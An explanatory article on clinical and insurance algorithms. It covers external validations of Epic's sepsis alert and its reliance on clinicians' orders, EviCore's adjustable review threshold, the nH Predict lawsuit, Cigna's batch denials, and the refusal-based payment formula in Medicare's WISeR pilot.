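Wong, Otles and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), tested the Epic sepsis alert on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using clinical criteria set by two federal health agencies. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the alert caught 33% and missed 1,709. The alert fired in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 12% of those involved sepsis.

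Even these figures overstate the alert's usefulness, because doctors had already started treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospital stays to find one such patient.

Researchers usually sum up a score's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The Michigan researchers found 0.63.

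Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the Michigan researchers granted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher said that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently, and that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Cull and colleagues later evaluated the model elsewhere, identifying sepsis from diagnosis codes, and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The hospitals also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the two results are consistent with a model that predicts its stand-in well and the clinical condition badly.

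The Epic sepsis model did worse at the hospitals with the most to gain from a good warning. In a study of nine hospitals, it performed less well where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### An echo of the clinicians' suspicion

The 2021 study counted every score up to the moment a patient met the definition of sepsis. But clinicians often act before then, by ordering a blood culture to look for bacteria, measuring lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen), or starting antibiotics. Epic's model used some of these actions, including antibiotic orders, as inputs. A rising score might therefore reflect the patient's condition or a doctor's existing concern.

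Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, separated the two by changing which scores they counted. They analysed 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and kept the hospital's threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
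| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before staff ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The bottom row shows the situation in which an early warning would be most useful. The score did no better than chance there. Since about 5% of all patients developed sepsis, a flagged patient was no more likely to have it than any other patient. This situation is common, since in 85% of sepsis cases staff had ordered some relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition.

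Some of the decline occurs because the record holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, age and medical history, with no information about what clinicians had ordered. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, which is consistent with Epic's score depending partly on clinicians' actions. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data may encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

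A score that reflects what clinicians already suspect is worse for the person reading it than one that is merely a weak signal. Suppose a doctor half suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The score then rises, and the doctor takes it as independent support for the diagnosis, although it partly reflects the doctor's own order. If nobody suspects sepsis, the score stays low because no one has ordered tests, and a busy nurse may read it as evidence that the patient is well. In both cases the score makes staff more confident without giving them new information. A clinician could guard against this only by knowing which inputs move the score.

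### What Epic said and what it changed

Epic responded to the 2024 study by citing hospitals that had reported benefits from the same model. Epic said these hospitals had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without using more of them, according to Becker's article *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*.

The claim about deaths is the weaker of the two. It comes from the study by Cull and colleagues, who compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the result has a high potential for bias. When a hospital campaigns against sepsis, staff look harder for it and diagnose milder cases. The death rate among diagnosed patients then falls even if the campaign saves nobody.

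The evidence on antibiotics is better. Researchers at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in the emergency department in which pharmacists as well as clinicians got the alert, and patients received antibiotics sooner. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed the trial in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News). Another evaluation, by Burgin and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. The MetroHealth result is compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alert can speed up treatment without giving the doctor new information. For instance, it might prompt a pharmacist to start preparing a drug that the doctor was about to order.

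Epic had also begun rebuilding the model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study came out, according to Becker's in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic released version 2 in 2022. A spokesperson, asked about false alarms in the old version, said that customers had always been able to tailor it.

Epic changed the training target from billing codes to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. It also replaced a formula that used the same weights at every hospital with a model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. STAT obtained corporate documents in which Epic recommended that hospitals retrain the model before clinical use, according to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

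This gave hospitals back some control. Dutta and colleagues describe how the work was divided at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts. Epic fixed the type of model, the list of inputs and the technical settings for training. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters. Its data now determine the model's weights, but Epic still chooses the target.

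Sepsis-3 is a better target than a billing code, but it is still a stand-in. When working from hospital records, researchers usually treat an infection as suspected if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore count as not having it, both in training and in testing. An early-warning tool most needs to find these patients, but researchers cannot tell from the data how many of them it misses.

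### How the newer version performs

Version 2 of the Epic sepsis alert is better than version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained version 2 on its own patients. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the study supported the vendor's figures.

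The model also seems to rely less on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC dropped slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still rely partly on clinicians' behaviour.

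False alarms remain the main difficulty. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2, without retraining it, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Like the Mass General Brigham team, they ran it without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts could not influence who received cultures and antibiotics.

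| Evaluation of version 2 | Retrained locally | Encounters | AUC | Threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 14 to 37, by site | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 198,494 | 0.89 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 31,951 | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

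At best, about one flagged patient in four had sepsis, compared with between one in fourteen and one in seven for version 1 at the same four health systems. An improvement of that size matters on a ward, but most of the alerts a nurse received would still be false.

The table shows that Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for testing at Tufts. That threshold would have caught well under 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37. The same default in the same software can therefore produce a different balance of missed cases and false alarms in each hospital.

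Wong, Currey and colleagues also had to leave out some patients, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour without a blood count. If they count as misses, an alert set to catch 60% of cases caught about 42%. Some of these misses aren't failures of the tool, since a patient who arrives with sepsis leaves little time for a forecast. But a doctor who hears that the alert "catches 60%" might want to know that the figure excludes these patients.

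The results also depend on what counts as one alert. In the table, each hospital stay is counted as flagged or not flagged, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues also judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop when they judged individual scores, to an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 over twelve hours, though they calculated it differently.

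Hospitals often mute the alert for some hours after it fires, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. In the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute reduced the hour-by-hour AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hides later alerts that would have been timely. The analysis covers only two and a half months at one hospital group, but it shows that a setting that seems like a mere convenience can undo much of a model's accuracy.

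None of these three evaluations compared a retrained model with the original version 2 on the same patients, so they cannot show how much retraining helped. They also did not test whether version 2 saves lives.

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below what Epic had reported. Epic told TechTarget that most of these studies had covered its first-generation models and that it too advises customers to test and customise their tools locally. Both points are fair, but in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

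### Which hospitals test their tools

Epic recommends local validation to address the variation between hospitals, and most independent researchers agree. This leaves the work to the hospitals, which differ widely in their ability to do it.

A study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, based on a 2023 survey, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Federal figures from ASTP for 2024 are higher. Of the hospitals using predictive AI that year, 82% said they evaluated accuracy and 74% said they evaluated bias.

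Much of the difference probably comes from how hospitals were counted, since ASTP's totals include those that had evaluated only a few of their models. The shares that had evaluated all or most of their models were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias in 2024, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. The figures are also self-reported. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and 15% of those that used models did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy. A hospital could answer "yes" after a study like the one at Mass General Brigham or after a brief review of the vendor's report.

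Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or had built their own models. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may be deterred from testing by cost or a lack of technical staff, may underestimate the possible harm, or may see no financial reason or legal duty to test. Hospitals without these characteristics are also less likely to have predictive AI. ASTP found it in 86% of hospitals that belonged to a group, 37% of independent hospitals, and half of critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds.

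Money and staff would not entirely solve the problem for the smallest hospitals, because they see too few cases. Two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham together had 102 sepsis cases during the five and a half months of the study by Dutta and colleagues, or about 50 each. If an alert caught 30 of 50 cases, the hospital's best estimate would be that it catches 60%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That range is too wide for choosing between two thresholds, let alone retraining a model. A hospital in a large group can use data from the group's other hospitals, but an independent one has to rely on the vendor or on results from hospitals unlike itself.

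The surveys may already describe the smaller part of the problem. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), an analysis of a 2025 survey, found that generative tools had become more common than the predictive models hospitals have learned to test. Hospitals can't check a drafted summary against a recorded outcome, as they can with a sepsis score.

A hospital testing a score has to choose which recorded outcome to compare it with, and even a well-funded hospital can choose the wrong one. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that tested the Optum score against its patients' costs the following year would have found it about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

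## Doctors who review insurance denials: EviCore and nH Predict

Health insurers use thresholds to determine which treatment requests reach a doctor, much as hospitals use them to determine which patients' scores reach a nurse. US insurers commonly require prior authorisation for expensive care, which means they pay for a scan, an operation or a stay in a nursing facility only if they have approved it beforehand. Software can approve many requests immediately, and the rest go to staff, who may refuse them. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many patients risk a refusal, even if a doctor makes every refusal.

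EviCore, which the insurance group Cigna owns, does this work for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. Unlike Epic or Practice Fusion, it both runs the algorithm and employs the reviewing doctors, so a doctor who objected to a setting would be objecting to their own employer.

### EviCore's dial

Most of what outsiders know about EviCore's methods comes from a 2024 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the Capitol Forum. It drew on internal documents and dozens of interviews, nearly all anonymous. A doctor's office enters the details of a request, and EviCore's algorithm estimates its chance of approval. If the estimate is high enough, the request is approved immediately. The algorithm cannot refuse a request. It sends the rest to EviCore's nurses and doctors, who compare them with the company's medical guidelines. Only a doctor can issue a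 final denial.

Some insiders called the algorithm "the dial", because EviCore could change how high the estimate had to be. According to five former employees, staff reviewed only requests that scored below the threshold, so raising it from 75% to 95% sent them many more, and more reviews led to more denials. Former employees said EviCore adjusted the algorithm when the company wasn't saving insurers enough to justify its contracts, sometimes without the insurers' knowledge. It could also lower the threshold if doctors or employers complained about denials. One former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to staff. Aetna did not directly say whether it used them, and Cigna did not respond on that point.

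EviCore replied, through Cigna, that it used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". It also said that it bases its decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client. Both statements could be true even if the former employees are right.

### More denials under the same standard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer receives 1,000 requests. The algorithm scores 600 of them at 95% or more, 250 between 75% and 95%, and 150 below 75%.

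| | Threshold at 75% | Threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 850 | 600 |
| Sent to staff | 150 | 400 |
| Denials if staff refuse 40% of everything they see | 60 | 160 |
| Denials if staff refuse 40% below 75% and 12% above it | 60 | 90 |
| Review time at 15 cases an hour | 10 hours | 27 hours |

If reviewers refuse a fixed 40% of what they see, raising the threshold produces 100 more denials, even though no reviewer has become stricter or changed a guideline.

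A fixed share is unrealistic, though, because the algorithm rated the extra 250 requests as more likely to deserve approval. Reviewers who judge each case on its merits should therefore deny a smaller share of them. If they deny 12%, total denials rise from 60 to 90, but the reviewers look more lenient because the share of reviewed cases they deny falls from 40% to 22.5%. Denials would stay at 60 only if the reviewers approved all the extra requests, as the algorithm would have done.

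The share could also be higher than the merits justify. A reviewer who knows that the algorithm declined to approve a request may expect to find something wrong with it. If the company kept the original ten hours of staffing for 400 cases, reviewers would also have 90 seconds for each case. Hurried reviewers might approve more requests or refuse more, depending on which takes less effort. EviCore says it most often denies requests because the patient's doctor left out necessary information, and a missing document is quicker to spot than a lack of medical need.

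The extra denials aren't necessarily wrong. Some treatments are useless or harmful, and a former EviCore account executive said that people can pick up grey areas that the algorithm misses. Either threshold also speeds up approvals compared with having staff read all 1,000 requests, so EviCore's description of its algorithm can be accurate. But raising the threshold delays sound requests to catch unsound ones. The reviewing doctor has no part in deciding how many delays are worth it, and sees only an increase in workload.

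### Savings targets and case quotas

EviCore charged some insurers a flat rate. It made more money from "risk contracts", under which it took on the cost of paying claims. In ProPublica's example, an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If EviCore keeps spending below that, it pockets the difference or splits it with the insurer. The company advertised a return of three dollars for every dollar an insurer spent on its services, and its salespeople boasted of a 15% increase in denials. (Medicare's WISeR pilot also ties vendors' pay to savings.)

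Cigna said that the teams that develop EviCore's algorithms and negotiate its contracts operate separately from the reviewers, to prevent conflicts of interest. This may protect a doctor's judgement on an individual file, but it doesn't separate the contracts from the threshold that determines how many files the reviewers receive.

Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancies who joined EviCore as a reviewer in 2018, described a quota of at least 15 cases an hour, or one every four minutes. Many of the cases came from doctors in other specialties. Miller also suggested improvements to the pregnancy guidelines, but EviCore rejected them, and Miller left after nine months. This is one person's account, and EviCore says its clinical staff report high engagement and satisfaction. If it is accurate, Miller had the authority to decide each case but often lacked the specialist knowledge, and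 had no influence over the guidelines even in Miller's own specialty.

Arkansas makes companies publish their denial rates. EviCore refused almost 20% of requests there, in full or in part, from 2021 onwards, while Medicare's private plans refused about 7% in 2022. EviCore concentrates on specialised and expensive procedures, so a higher rate doesn't by itself show that its reviewers are too strict. Denial rates also leave out the requests that doctors never make. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, requests for heart scans fell 38% in a little over a year under EviCore. A company executive called this the "sentinel effect" and said that doctors who know someone is watching make fewer inappropriate requests. Doctors told ProPublica that the effort of fighting such companies also discourages them from making legitimate requests.

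A treating doctor can be sued after a reviewer refuses the care the doctor requested. In 2021 a doctor in Ohio twice asked to examine the heart of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder, with a catheter. EviCore refused both times. It later approved a cheaper stress test, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after taking it. Of four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted, three thought the catheter examination was appropriate and one would have started with the stress test. Cupp's daughter sued the insurer, EviCore, the hospital and the doctor. The family's lawyer later dropped the insurer and EviCore, leaving the hospital and the doctor, who both deny wrongdoing. Suits over employer-funded plans have to go to federal court, where the case law favours insurers. Regulators' penalties also tend to be light. When Connecticut found more than 77 violations in 196 EviCore files, it fined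 the company $16,000.

### nH Predict and the timing of reviews

The dispute over nH Predict is about when a patient's care should end. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth manages post-hospital care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits. Many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where they get daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, so a plan saves money if patients leave sooner.

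nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in the facility. A past stay is a stand-in for need, much as cost was for illness in the Optum score. If insurers cut earlier patients' stays too short, the tool would learn from the shortened stays.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death. In November 2023 his estate and other members sued in federal court. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended.

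They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients with a denial appealed, and that about 90% of those who appealed won. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, though news reports often call it a "90% error rate". Of 10,000 patients with a denial, 20 would have appealed and 18 would have won, leaving 9,980 cases that nobody re-examined. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the others could be much lower.

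The most specific allegation is that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, attributes the target to internal documents that STAT obtained. Such a target would leave almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to an average across many patients, staff could make exceptions but would have to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

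UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed doctors. They apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, according to the company, do not rely on nH Predict. The company says the tool helps families and staff plan for the patient's return home.

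The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. At each review, a coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor. An estimate that is too short could therefore lead to an earlier review, and so an earlier chance of denial, even if the doctor never saw the estimate. UnitedHealth says the coordinator's clinical judgement ultimately determines the schedule. How much freedom coordinators have in practice depends on whether the 1% target existed and, if so, how managers enforced it.

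### Evidence from Congress and the inspector general

No trial has yet tested either side's account, but Senate investigators have seen some of the insurers' internal records. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Its refusal rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

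These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. They cover admissions to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about the end of a stay. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 did describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was mistaken if it meant that the tool decided admissions.

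In another document, investigators found a projected stay of 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further cover on day 17. This case fits both accounts. The estimate might have determined the refusal itself, or only the date of a review at which a doctor refused.

The clearest evidence in the Senate report concerns a different UnitedHealthcare tool, which worked much like EviCore's dial. In 2021 the company tested a model that sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to hold for staff. It weighed factors including how often the company already denied the service and how much labour an automatic approval would save. Minutes of an internal committee record that testing led to faster handling and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that reviewers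 had previously missed, which could be a real improvement in accuracy. As the investigators point out, clinicians still made the denials, but they made more of them when they used the new system.

CVS built and tested a model to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In 2022 CVS also postponed a plan to require prior authorisation less often, because it would have lost too much in savings. In both cases the company weighed the financial effect before any reviewer looked at a case.

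Newer figures complicate the case against nH Predict. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for nursing-facility admission in June 2024. naviHealth processed half of them and refused 14% of those it processed, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%, according to the American Hospital Association. UnitedHealthcare's own refusal rate was 12.9%, almost the same as in 2022, according to a letter to the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Yet UnitedHealth told the court that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of admission reviews. If that is right, refusals stayed high without the tool. Guidelines, targets and staffing may matter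 more, or reviewers may have kept habits they formed while using it, as doctors seem to have done after Practice Fusion removed its alert.

The inspector general's findings also cast doubt on the doctors' original decisions. The 19 companies in the study refused 12% of requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the companies reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95%* (2026). Out of 1,000 requests, that means 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. Some reversals may have followed new paperwork rather than a medical mistake. Even so, when insurers reverse 95% of appealed refusals, review by a licensed doctor is weak protection for the roughly 98 patients who didn't appeal.

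### Where the lawsuit stands

The case against UnitedHealth will not settle most of these questions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on insurance documents in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their insurance claims. The court has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether nH Predict's estimates were any good.

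In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about nH Predict's design goals, including whether the company meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company also had to produce records on the pay and performance reviews of coordinators and medical directors, and on oversight by its internal AI board. The court did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. It also did not rule on whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

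On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Under the schedule from May, the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the trial would not start before about December 2027. When Potter reviewed the case in late September, no court had found that nH Predict denied anyone care. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

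### What a doctor's signature guarantees

Several states have responded by trying to ensure that a person makes the decision. California's SB 1120 was the only such law any state passed in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA AI state advocacy and policy priorities* (2024). Under SB 1120, only a doctor or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must not replace individual decision-making or discriminate, and must be open to audit. Bills in Oklahoma and New York would have let software approve requests but required a doctor to review refusals.

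EviCore and naviHealth both say they already work this way. Cigna's PxDx system formally did too, since a doctor signed every denial. PxDx handled bills for inexpensive tests and procedures that patients had already had. Cigna kept a list of which tests it accepted for which diagnoses, and an algorithm picked out claims that didn't match. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

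According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At EviCore's reported rate of 15 cases an hour, the same work would have taken 20,000 hours. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. The decisions depended almost entirely on the list. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to it in 2014, staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year, and the company added the test.

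Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that PxDx was meant to speed up payment and did not stop anyone getting care. Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said that its legality seemed unclear, but that Cigna's lawyers approved the system.

SB 1120 probably applies to this practice, since a doctor who never opens the file can hardly be making an individual decision. A regulator would still have to discover the practice, because the signature on a denial letter doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the review.

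SB 1120 does less to restrict EviCore's adjustable threshold for sending requests to staff. A doctor who opens the file, applies the guidelines and refuses the request has made the decision the law requires, whether the threshold was 75% or 95%. Sending a request to staff delays it, but if every referral broke the law's ban on tools that "delay" care, insurers could not send doubtful cases to a doctor, which the law is meant to make them do. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standard.

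The requirements that the American Medical Association lists also largely leave out workload and pay. They set no minimum time per case and no limit on quotas. A four-minute review might be enough to satisfy the law for a simple scan but not for a complicated cancer. The requirements also don't cover contracts that reward lower spending, although Jones thought these called into question whether a company could review requests objectively, as the law requires. State laws may not bind Medicare Advantage plans anyway, for the same reason that most of the Lokken claims failed. Federal guidance from 2024 lets those plans use AI to assist with coverage decisions as long as the AI doesn't override Medicare's rules on medical necessity.

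The American Medical Association wants reviewing doctors to specialize in the condition under review, and wants the treating doctor to be able to discuss the case before a refusal. Both measures would improve individual reviews without affecting how many there are. Its call for regular audits of whether a system increases denials comes closer to addressing the threshold, because raising the threshold can increase total denials even when every file looks sound. Auditors would also need to know what share of requests the software sent to staff each month and when the company changed the threshold. Without those records, they could not tell whether a change in denials came from the threshold or from what doctors were requesting.

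## Medicare's WISeR pilot and its payment formula

In January 2026 the US government introduced this kind of review into traditional Medicare, where it pays for care directly instead of through a private plan. Doctors treating these patients had rarely needed prior authorisation, which is permission in advance. In 2023 it applied to less than 1% of spending under Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

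The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. One technology company reviews the requests in each state, and Medicare pays it a share of the spending that its refusals avoid. EviCore's contracts with insurers are private, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has published WISeR's payment rules. Anyone can therefore estimate how much a company earns from a refusal.

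### What needs approval and who decides

CMS chose services that it considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse and that already had published coverage rules. These services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some states, skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds that won't heal. The pilot excludes emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

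A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient by sending the patient's records to the vendor. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Or the doctor can treat first and send the bill, and the same vendor then reviews the claim and makes a decision before Medicare pays it.

The vendor's software checks each request against Medicare's coverage rules. CMS wants the software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. The vendor can refuse a request on medical grounds only after one of its licensed clinicians has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not meet the rules. Vendors can also refuse requests that contain technical errors or lack documents. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

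EviCore's reviewers apply the company's own guidelines, but WISeR's vendors must apply Medicare's, which takes one important choice away from them. They still choose the software that sorts the requests, much as private insurers choose their approval thresholds.

### What one refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each refusal that qualifies:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

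The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that state has the service, excluding the patient's share of the bill. It is based on the previous twelve months of paid claims. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service in that state that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it so that vendors aren't paid for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The vendor gets 25% of the remainder. CMS then adjusts the payment for the vendor's quality score, which covers accuracy and timeliness. Vendors that score 85% or more receive the full payment, those that score from 60% to 84% receive 95% of it, and those that score lower receive 90%.

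In the table below, the benchmarks and the 5% discount are assumed, and the other percentages are CMS's.

| | Back injection | Nerve stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark (assumed) | $800 | $20,000 |
| After a 5% discount (assumed) | $760 | $19,000 |
| Payment with a top quality score | $190 | $4,750 |
| Payment with a middle quality score | $180.50 | $4,512.50 |
| Payment with the lowest quality score | $171 | $4,275 |

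The vendor earns nothing for an approval. If the doctor treats the patient first and the vendor then denies the claim, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount it would have paid on that claim.

Vendors also pay for every review. Suppose a review costs $40. A vendor that approves a back injection loses $40. If it refuses and the refusal stands, it makes $150. If it refuses and then approves the request on resubmission, it has paid for two reviews and loses $80. With these figures, refusing is more profitable on average than approving if more than about 17% of refusals stand. For the nerve stimulator, the threshold is below 1%. These calculations describe only the financial incentive and don't show that any vendor refuses requests it believes it should approve.

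The formula also does not account for what happens to the patient next. If someone who is refused an injection has surgery instead, Medicare may spend more than before, but the vendor still gets its share of the injection's "averted" cost.

### What the safeguards change

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists four safeguards against wrongful refusals: review by a clinician, audits, a single payment per patient and service, and repayment after a successful appeal.

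Clinician review prevents a vendor from refusing care by software alone. It also makes refusals more expensive than automatic approvals, so the break-even point is somewhat higher than 17%. But the clinician works for a company that earns money only from refusals. The participant guide sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't require the clinician to form a view before seeing the software's output. A vendor could therefore comply by having clinicians sign refusals in batches, much as happened at Cigna, although an audit might then find the errors.

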